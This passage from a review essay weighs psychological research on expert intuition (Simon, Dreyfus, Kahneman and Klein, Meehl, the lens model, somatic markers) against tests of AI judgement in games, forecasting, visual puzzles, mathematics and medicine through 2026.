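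Byrnes argues that this should hold for the brain's cortex in general. Any process in the cortex that helps a person survive must do so by using a regularity in the world, for example to make better predictions. People can understand what such a process is for and write a program that serves the same purpose. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons, because any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

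One of Byrnes's examples of things that resist explanation was a question about which very short computer programs eventually stop. In 2024, volunteers settled the case he had mentioned. The result does not weaken his main argument that builders can often do without the explanation.

Byrnes himself says the argument is weaker for inborn reactions. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499. Evolution would keep it, but there would be no neat account of what it is for. Some human intuitions about other people could be like this. To reproduce them exactly, an engineer might have to learn them case by case from human behaviour. An engineer who wanted good judgements would have less reason to copy an instinct that is wrong in almost half of all cases.

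Byrnes also assumes that every useful process has a purpose that people can grasp. An experienced nurse may respond to hundreds of small signs, and there may be no short description of what they have in common. This is less of a problem for machines than for theorists, because a network can learn a rule with hundreds of parts from examples, as long as someone has enough examples and records the right signs. Byrnes calls his confidence a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Even if it does, he may still be right about building AI.

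### Copying a brain and matching it

The gaps in neuroscience matter most for anyone who wants to copy a brain. A copy that leaves out an important signal may behave wrongly in ways nobody notices until the situation changes. The gaps also make it hard to estimate how much computing power a copy would need. The 2025 report puts a mouse brain at about 10^14 FLOP/s, but its website, where Zanichelli and colleagues present the same research, gives 5 to 10 × 10^15, or 50 to 100 times as much. For a human brain, the website gives about 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power that is enough to do a person's tasks.

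A machine that works on different principles from the brain does not have to contain every mechanism neuroscientists discover there. Any undiscovered mechanisms already contribute to how well people judge, so finding one would not raise the standard a machine has to meet. If a program diagnoses a disease as accurately as experienced doctors do, it will still do so after someone discovers a new kind of signal in the doctors' brains. The discovery would be more useful where the program does worse than the doctors, because it might show engineers what to add.

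## Psychological studies of human intuition and judgement

How hard it is for AI to match human judgement depends on how good that judgement is. Both sides of the debate usually assume it is very good. Psychologists have tested this since the 1940s and found that expert intuition is excellent at some tasks and almost worthless at others. They have also tried to explain how experts can see an answer without deliberate reasoning.

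### Intuition as recognition

Chess was convenient for early studies of intuition because the results of games show who is better. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for a few seconds.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to recreate it on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. Chase and Simon then put the pieces on random squares. The master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the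 beginner had done on real positions.

The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon thought he recognised familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each as a single item, much as a reader remembers a word instead of its letters. The players' timing fitted this idea. They put pieces down in quick bursts separated by longer pauses, and the pieces in a burst tended to defend one another or stand side by side.

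The experiment had only three players, though its results agreed with de Groot's. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) cites an estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

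Simon, who was also a founder of AI research, concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation acts as a cue that brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. On this view, an experienced nurse recognises a dangerously ill baby the same way she recognises that a friend is tired.

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions. Most commanders thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. They came up with it by recognizing the kind of situation they faced, then checked it more slowly by imagining carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

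Other people may be able to describe the signs an expert recognises even if the expert cannot. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a serious infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. The researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs from their answers. Some of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital and wrote a course for new nurses.

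If Simon was right, intuition is a process that a neural network can also carry out, since training connects patterns in the input with responses. But his account does not explain how an expert knows which resemblances matter in a case that does not exactly match any earlier one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would fail at this.

### Dreyfus and the five stages of skill

Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the early 1960s, while teaching at MIT. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus doubted this and was right about the date, although he lost a game to a chess program in 1967.

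In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided the learning of a skill into five stages. They used driving as one of their examples:

1. A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also responds to signs that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal, decides what to pay attention to and feels responsible for the result.
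4. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is approaching a bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. An expert slows down without deciding anything.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that people use rules while they are learning and stop using them as they become skilled, so an expert who is asked for her rules goes back to the ones she used as a beginner. They described an informal test in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding left him little attention for working out moves.

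Simon could accept that result, because recognition does not need conscious calculation either. He thought recognition depended on a large store of patterns and the information attached to them, whereas Dreyfus thought that what people notice depends on their bodies, needs and culture, and that nobody could write this background down as a set of facts. For example, we see a chair as something to sit on because we have legs that bend and get tired.

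This criticism was very damaging to the AI of the time. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. If experts do not work by rules, the interviews will produce only the rules that a competent performer follows, and the program will never get beyond competence.

Neural networks avoid much of the problem because no expert has to state rules for them. They follow something more like Turing's laws of behaviour than his rules of conduct. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus accepted that networks were a more promising approach. Hubert said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over", meaning that researchers had given up the approach he had attacked.

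Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart still had an objection to neural networks. Any set of examples can be generalised to new cases in many ways, and they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, our emotions and something like our bodies. They told a story about an army network that seemed to have learnt to pick out photographs containing tanks. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and those without in another, so the network may have learnt to recognise the weather instead. The story may not be true, but researchers have since found the same fault in real programs, including some that read X-rays.

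In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland defended this part of Dreyfus's argument, holding that computers will not have human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. The argument is strongest for skills that people learn by handling things. As Fjelland might expect, models trained on only as much text as a child hears do badly on questions about everyday physical actions. But models trained on far more text do much better, even without bodies, so written descriptions can replace at least some of the handling.

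The fault in the tank story also has an ordinary remedy, training the network on photographs from all kinds of weather. Dreyfus could reply that people know without such training that the weather is irrelevant, and that nobody can think of every irrelevant detail in advance. This is a reason to expect mistakes in unfamiliar situations and to test for them, but it does not show that having a body is the only way to avoid them.

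### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing that intuition leads people astray. In their 2009 article, the two set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed about most things. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if two conditions hold:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
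2. People can learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and a sick baby shows signs of infection. Fire commanders and nurses who have seen many cases can learn to recognise these signs. Share prices are harder to predict, because traders have already acted on any public information that would help. Experts also do poorly at long-term political forecasting. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and reported in 2005 that they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

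A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill shows over a long series of games. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

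A strong feeling of knowing is a poor guide to whether someone is right. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he remained sure even after the training school's results showed his assessments were almost worthless. Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* a clear consensus among researchers that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

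Learning programs, like people, need regularities and feedback. Where people's intuition has proved trustworthy, the environment must contain regularities that a program could also learn, as long as someone records the cues and there are enough cases. A machine can easily match experts in environments without regularities, because the experts themselves do little better than guess.

A program may still need far more cases than a person does. But the two conditions, practice and valid cues, make it less likely that reliable intuition comes from a mysterious faculty. We might expect such a faculty to work sometimes when either condition is missing, and Kahneman and Klein attribute any such success to luck.

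### Experts against formulas

Many environments fall between the firefighter's and the share trader's, with cues that exist but are weak. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes predicted included success at college and whether offenders would commit further crimes. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

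Meehl, himself a psychotherapist, wrote in a 1956 article that a clinician has certain powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because she is an organism like her client. This view somewhat resembles Dreyfus's emphasis on the body, but Meehl did not expect those powers to help much in making straightforward predictions.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviews 136 studies that compared formulas with human judges at predicting people's health and behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the judges did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Kahneman and Klein warn against treating this as proof that people are inept, because most of the tasks had weak or complicated cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies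 also include few cases of clinicians missing a simple sign that would have given them the answer.

One advantage of the formulas is that they always give the same answer to the same case. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured how much this matters. Meehl had collected the results of a personality questionnaire from 861 psychiatric patients, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used each patient's 11 scores to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic.

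Goldberg built a separate formula for each psychologist, weighting the 11 scores so that their total came as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to build the formula, so it could only copy the psychologist's way of judging, including any mistakes. He then compared the formula's totals and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

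| Method | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights for the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Adding three of the scores and subtracting two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

Goldberg's formulas, each built to copy one psychologist's judgements, were more accurate than the psychologists themselves in 25 of 29 cases. The gain was small, but the formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

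He thought people apply their own methods inconsistently because they get bored, tired and distracted. The average rating of all 29 psychologists supports this explanation. Averaging cancels out most random variation, and a formula built to imitate the average rating was no better than the average itself.

### The lens model

Goldberg's result follows from an equation that psychologists call the lens model. Suppose a manager uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do in a job. Let r be the correlation between her predictions and how well they actually do. Then

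r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible formula for predicting it from the test scores, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from those scores. R_s is the correlation between the manager's predictions and a formula that copies her, so it measures how consistently she follows such a formula. G is the correlation between the two formulas, which is high if she gives each test about the right weight. C measures whether she knows anything useful that neither formula captures.

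Take R_e = 0.6, G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.7, and suppose for now that C is zero. The manager's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38.

A formula that copies her has the same G but is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1 and its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Her understanding of the job is almost as good as the best formula, but she loses nearly a third of her accuracy because she applies that understanding inconsistently.

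She can make up the loss if she has enough extra knowledge. In this example, the second part of the equation is C × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57 × C. It has to add 0.16 for her to match her copy, so C must be about 0.28. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, C was 0.08.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results of this kind from 259 experimental tasks. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and formulas copied from the judges had an estimated correlation of 0.64. That estimate may be slightly too high, because it does not come from testing the formulas on new cases. But *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that the formulas did even better after corrections for flaws in the original studies.

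Karelaia and Hogarth also found signs that people know things the formulas leave out. In most experiments, judges received the cues as a list of numbers, and C, which measures such knowledge, averaged 0.03. In others, judges had to work out the cues from the case themselves, and C averaged 0.13. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues scored 0.62, while those who received them as numbers scored 0.46. C was also higher for experts than for novices, though the experts were no more accurate overall.

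People may add more by noticing information than by weighing it. In many of the best-known studies where human judgement did worse than a formula, someone had already reduced the patient or applicant to a set of numbers. A defender of intuition can fairly argue that this removed the part of the work that experts do best.

### Broken legs and the choice of variables

Meehl himself thought of the most famous objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula that is usually right about a certain professor predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. A person understands at once what a broken leg means, but no list of variables can include every such rare event.

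Meehl replied that clinicians seldom have evidence as clear as a broken leg, and that they see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula chooses between two answers and is right 70 per cent of the time. A doctor overrules it in 100 cases that look exceptional to her, but only 10 of them are. The formula would have been wrong about those 10 and right about 63 of the other 90, so by overruling it she gets 37 cases right instead of 63. She would do better than the formula only if at least 29 of the 100 were real exceptions.

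The objection is still a good one where exceptions are common or mistakes about them do serious harm. Klein values experts partly because they notice when something about a case does not fit. To match them, a machine would have to use general knowledge of the world to recognise a rare event, even if nobody had listed it in advance. Meehl's formulas did not include such knowledge. A language model is trained on many accounts of events such as broken legs, so researchers can test whether it can use that information.

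Another reply is that the formulas depend on human judgement, because people choose the variables. Robyn Dawes made this point in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), though he strongly supported formulas. He argued that people are good at picking out which information matters but much worse at combining it. If people choose sensible variables, a formula that weights each variable equally often predicts better than an expert.

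One of his examples was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. Experts rated each type for its power to stop an attacker, the injury it would cause and the danger to bystanders, and a formula combined the three ratings with equal weight. The harder part was deciding that those three things mattered and should count equally. People had to do that, because it was a judgement about values that ballistic data could not settle.

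Neural networks have weakened this reply since 1979, because they can find useful features in raw images or text without anyone specifying those features. They still depend on what someone chose to record. If nobody had recorded the signs that the nurses in Crandall's study relied on, a program trained on the hospital's records could not have learnt them.

Kahneman and Klein list further conditions for using a formula. It needs a reliable measure of success and a large enough set of similar cases, its benefit must justify its cost, and circumstances must be unlikely to change so much that it goes out of date. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers in lending to individuals, which meets these conditions well. The conditions are poorly met when an editor chooses between two good manuscripts, because editors do not agree on what success is, and this also makes it hard to show that the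 editor's own judgement is any good.

### Does good judgement need bodily emotion?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. They had normal intelligence and memory but made terrible decisions in everyday life, much like the man Sutskever remembered reading about. Damasio proposed that the brain marks options with the bodily feelings that followed similar choices in the past, which he called somatic markers. He thought that his patients no longer had these feelings when they made decisions.

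Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 of pretend money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that every ten cards from A or B lose the player $250 overall, while every ten from C or D gain $250.

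Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks, and began to avoid them, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not show this sweating reaction. The researchers concluded that bodily signals guide people towards good choices before conscious knowledge does.

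Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this conclusion in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players only general questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland asked detailed ones, such as how much the player expected to win or lose from each deck. They found that players who were choosing well nearly always knew enough to explain why. If so, the task does not show that feelings come before knowledge. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the two groups argued about it again in 2005.

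Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating, so they could not say whether knowledge or sweating came first in the same players. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both. They questioned players after every ten cards, and most began to show some knowledge of the decks at about the twentieth card. The players did well, but their sweating before a draw did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) describes a task with payoffs that changed over time, and its results also failed to support Damasio's theory.

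In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation for the patients' poor choices. In the original task, the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so a player learns to prefer them and then has to change her mind. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage played as well as healthy people. Their problem in this task may therefore be difficulty changing a learnt preference rather than a missing gut feeling.

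Emotion may well help people make decisions outside the laboratory, where they have far more options and less time to think, but this would not show that a machine needs a body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, in Damasio's own theory the brain often skips the bodily reaction and uses a stored substitute. A program can also solve the gambling task by keeping a running average for each deck. After ten cards from each, the averages are a loss of $25 a card for decks A and B and a gain of $25 for C and D.

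Real decisions usually have no set dollar value, so a machine needs some substitute for people's inborn reward signals. The gambling experiments are evidence that such a signal can be useful, but they do not show that it must be a bodily response such as sweating palms.

### Does judgement require caring?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought that machines lack something more basic than a gut feeling. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he separated reckoning, which is calculation, however sophisticated, from judgement, which is deliberate thought that has ethical commitments and suits the situation. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that Cantwell Smith thought current AI only reckons because it does not "give a damn" about the results. Cantwell Smith took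 the phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus.

Schrier illustrates the idea with a program that can label a picture as a cat. A dinner guest might refuse to apply the label because the cat would then become the main course, while knowing that refusing could upset the host. The guest has a stake in what happens and can suffer from a mistake, as every living thing can. Cantwell Smith was sympathetic to the view that minds are physical and did not rule out a machine with a real stake in the world, but he denied that more data or computing power would produce such a machine.

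If judgement requires caring by definition, a machine that does not care cannot have judgement, however good its decisions are. This claim is about what to call the machine's decisions and does not predict that they will be worse. A hospital could accept it and still use the machine because patients recovered more often with its help.

Schrier also reports the claim that no algorithm written so far could ever reject an input because it is impossible, or protest that something is morally wrong. Taken literally, this is false, because a hospital database can reject a patient's age of 212, and developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Cantwell Smith could answer that neither program means anything by its refusal. But if a program refuses whenever a thoughtful person would, its performance doesn't show whether it means anything.

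A better prediction is that a system with no stake in the truth will not check its beliefs against the world. People who care about a result notice when the figures do not make sense and check them again. Kahneman and Klein offer a little support for this. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied, and the two researchers suggest that the personal risk firefighters face may be one reason. A machine that did not care about the truth might therefore do well on clearly stated problems but fail when the problem was wrongly stated.

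Caring is not enough for good judgement, since traders with their own money at stake still overrate their skill. It is also unnecessary for many predictions. The formulas in Goldberg's study had no capacity to care about the patients, yet they were usually more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Cantwell Smith would call that reckoning, and the researchers had indeed already decided what to predict and which information to use. His argument applies best to open-ended work where nobody has made those decisions.

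Even there, the decision improves because of the checking. An engineer could try to build a machine that looks for signs that its information is wrong, stops when it finds them and asks for help. If such machines kept missing errors that careful people catch, however their makers trained them, that would be evidence that caring does something no substitute can do. If they caught as many errors as careful people do, Cantwell Smith's distinction might still matter when deciding who should answer for a bad decision, because a machine with nothing to lose cannot be held responsible the way a doctor can.

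## Machines tested against people on intuition and judgement

Researchers can compare a machine's decisions with a person's without first settling whether the machine cares about what it decides. Many early comparisons used board games, because a game has a clear winner and good players distinguish what they see at a glance from what they have to work out.

### Games at a glance

Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by calculating, so its victory was weak evidence about intuition. That approach kept failing at Go long afterwards. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and strong players often can't explain a move except by saying that it looks right.

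In 2016 David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. They trained one component, the policy network, on 30 million positions from games between strong players, and it learnt to predict the next move correctly 57 per cent of the time. They then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved network won 85 per cent of its games without looking ahead against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength that tried out 100,000 continuations before each move.

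This is close to intuition as Simon understood it. The network turns a pattern on the board into a move within a few milliseconds, without calculating the opponent's possible replies.

The full AlphaGo also searched ahead, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its most famous move came in the second game. The policy network gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but AlphaGo chose it because the results of further search outweighed that first impression.

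The ratings of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's next version, show how much search adds. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every loss. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it picked moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 with search. The program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 was rated 3,144. So without search, the network was nearly good enough to beat a professional, but it had almost no chance against the same network with search.

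Chess networks can also play very well without search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained a network on 15 billion estimates of how good a move was. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The estimates came from Stockfish, a chess program that does search, so the network learned to make quick judgements from the results of long calculation, much as a person might by studying analysed games. The team also let Stockfish help choose moves once a game was practically won, because the network didn't plan ahead and sometimes failed to finish.

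The network needed far more examples than a person does. Someone who considered one move every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take more than 14,000 years to get through 15 billion moves. This hardly matters for chess, because examples are easy to produce and the rules never change.

### Forecasting

World events have no fixed rules, and a forecaster can't look up the answer because it doesn't exist yet. After his long study of experts, Tetlock found that some people do consistently well on questions about the next few months. He called them superforecasters, and machines have to match people like them.

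Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' score against the bots is

100 × ln(p / q),

where p is the probability that the professionals gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability that the bots gave to it. A score of zero means that the two did equally well. The table uses the average scores that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. Its last column translates each into the probability that the professionals would have given to the right answer on a question where the bots gave it 50 per cent.

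| Season | Professionals' lead | Their probability when the bots gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50.1% |

The lead in the summer of 2026 is too small to separate the two teams statistically. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals were clearly ahead.

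The best people still have a small advantage over the best single bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Most bots are much worse than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, and an AI came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August a bot led the summer contest, with two people close behind (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When that contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won before. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large influence on who wins, and the steady shift in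 the results is better evidence than any one victory.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. The company also objects that the contests use short-term questions. This does limit what the contests can prove, since a bot might be good at following the news but bad at predicting how a country will change over ten years. But Tetlock's earlier study found that people's own long-term forecasts are poor, so they set a low standard for machines to match.

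### Unfamiliar and everyday problems

Forecasters predict new events, but they answer the same kind of question repeatedly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard, tried to remove that familiarity too. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher for using fewer moves. People could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

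By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. Developers had eight months to prepare for this kind of game, so the models might not do as well on the next unfamiliar kind. But the results show that it would have been wrong to conclude in March that machines lacked some essential ability to explore and adapt.

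*Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), presents a test of 544 questions so easy that a mistake looks absurd. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try.

The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also counted how often a model got every variant in a group right every time they asked. By this measure the five best models averaged only 86 per cent. Consistency matters because small error rates add up. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would answer ten questions in a row correctly only 74 per cent of the time.

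Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People also make careless mistakes, and a fair comparison would ask them the same questions as many times. The type of mistake is more informative than the number of mistakes. Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

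Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) reported a much larger gap on a test of visual intuition. The test has 522 questions about things that a photograph or video implies without showing directly. One asks which way the wind is blowing in a picture of a flag. The answer is towards the camera, but three leading models answered "from right to left" on all three attempts. Another asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1 per cent overall, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. On questions about what people in a scene intend or are paying attention to, people scored 89.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 46.1.

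People make these judgements at a glance, using skills that are among those evolution had longest to refine. The scoring somewhat favours people, because people wrote the questions and decided what a complete answer had to include, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of 40 points.

However, the gap is closing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer, scored 30.0 per cent, more than 20 points above OpenAI's best score a few months earlier. Elorian's figures predate the models released in November. They are good evidence that machines did not match people at this kind of intuition in October 2026, but only weakly suggest a permanent limit.

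### Mathematical insight

Machines have done far better at solving mathematical problems, which people find much harder. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced the 372 results the company released in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63 per cent of these as complete solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions to special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many possibilities. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing and cost perhaps $100 to $1,000.

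On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers for which the sum itself makes no sense. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly one half. It follows that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x.

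*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several checking programs, that every step was valid, and also checked that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis.

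Penrose's formal argument concerned only Gödel sentences, and a proof in Lean stays within a formal system, so it does not affect that argument. But his idea of an insight beyond computation was interesting mainly because it seemed to explain how people do mathematics. If any mathematical work needed insight, proving the Riemann hypothesis did, so either a computer can have that insight or it can do the work without it.

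A defender of Penrose could credit the insight to Alpöge, who guided Claude through months of work. This reply is less convincing for OpenAI's results, because Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt. Penrose might say that the insight lies in choosing the problems, axioms and definitions, which people still did. If so, finding the proof no longer requires insight, though mathematicians used to think that was where they needed it most.

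Many mathematicians object to treating such results as the goal. Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is the purpose of mathematics. The Riemann proof illustrates their point. Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical writing because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. It may take years before anyone can explain the main ideas.

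When people solved hard problems, a proof usually brought understanding, because somebody had to understand the proof to find it. A machine can now produce a proof without the understanding. This doesn't make the machine worse at proving theorems, but a mathematician also has to explain ideas and decide which questions are worth asking, and machines can do those tasks well or badly too. So the medallists' objection may simply mean that researchers have tested machines on only one part of the job, which could be true whether or not a machine privately understands anything.

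### Doctors and drivers

Medical judgement involves more than giving a final answer, and two randomised studies from 2025 tested different parts of it. In the first, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google compared 20 family doctors with AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversations. Actors played patients from 159 written cases and consulted both by text message, without knowing which was which. AMIE had to decide what to ask instead of receiving a prepared list of facts about the patient. Its diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

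Using text messages favoured the machine over the doctors, who normally see and examine their patients. An actor typing answers also can't show the grey skin or odd stillness that might alarm an experienced nurse. The study is therefore strong evidence about reasoning from what patients report, but hardly any evidence about noticing signs they don't mention.

Ethan Goh and colleagues studied treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. They gave 92 doctors written cases based on real patients and let half the doctors use GPT-4, a model from 2023. A panel of experts had agreed in advance how to mark the decisions. Doctors who used the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

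The marking scheme makes the comparison possible, but neither a doctor nor a machine can score better than the panel's own judgement, because a wise choice that the panel did not think of earns no credit. This limit applies to both, so the scheme doesn't obviously favour either.

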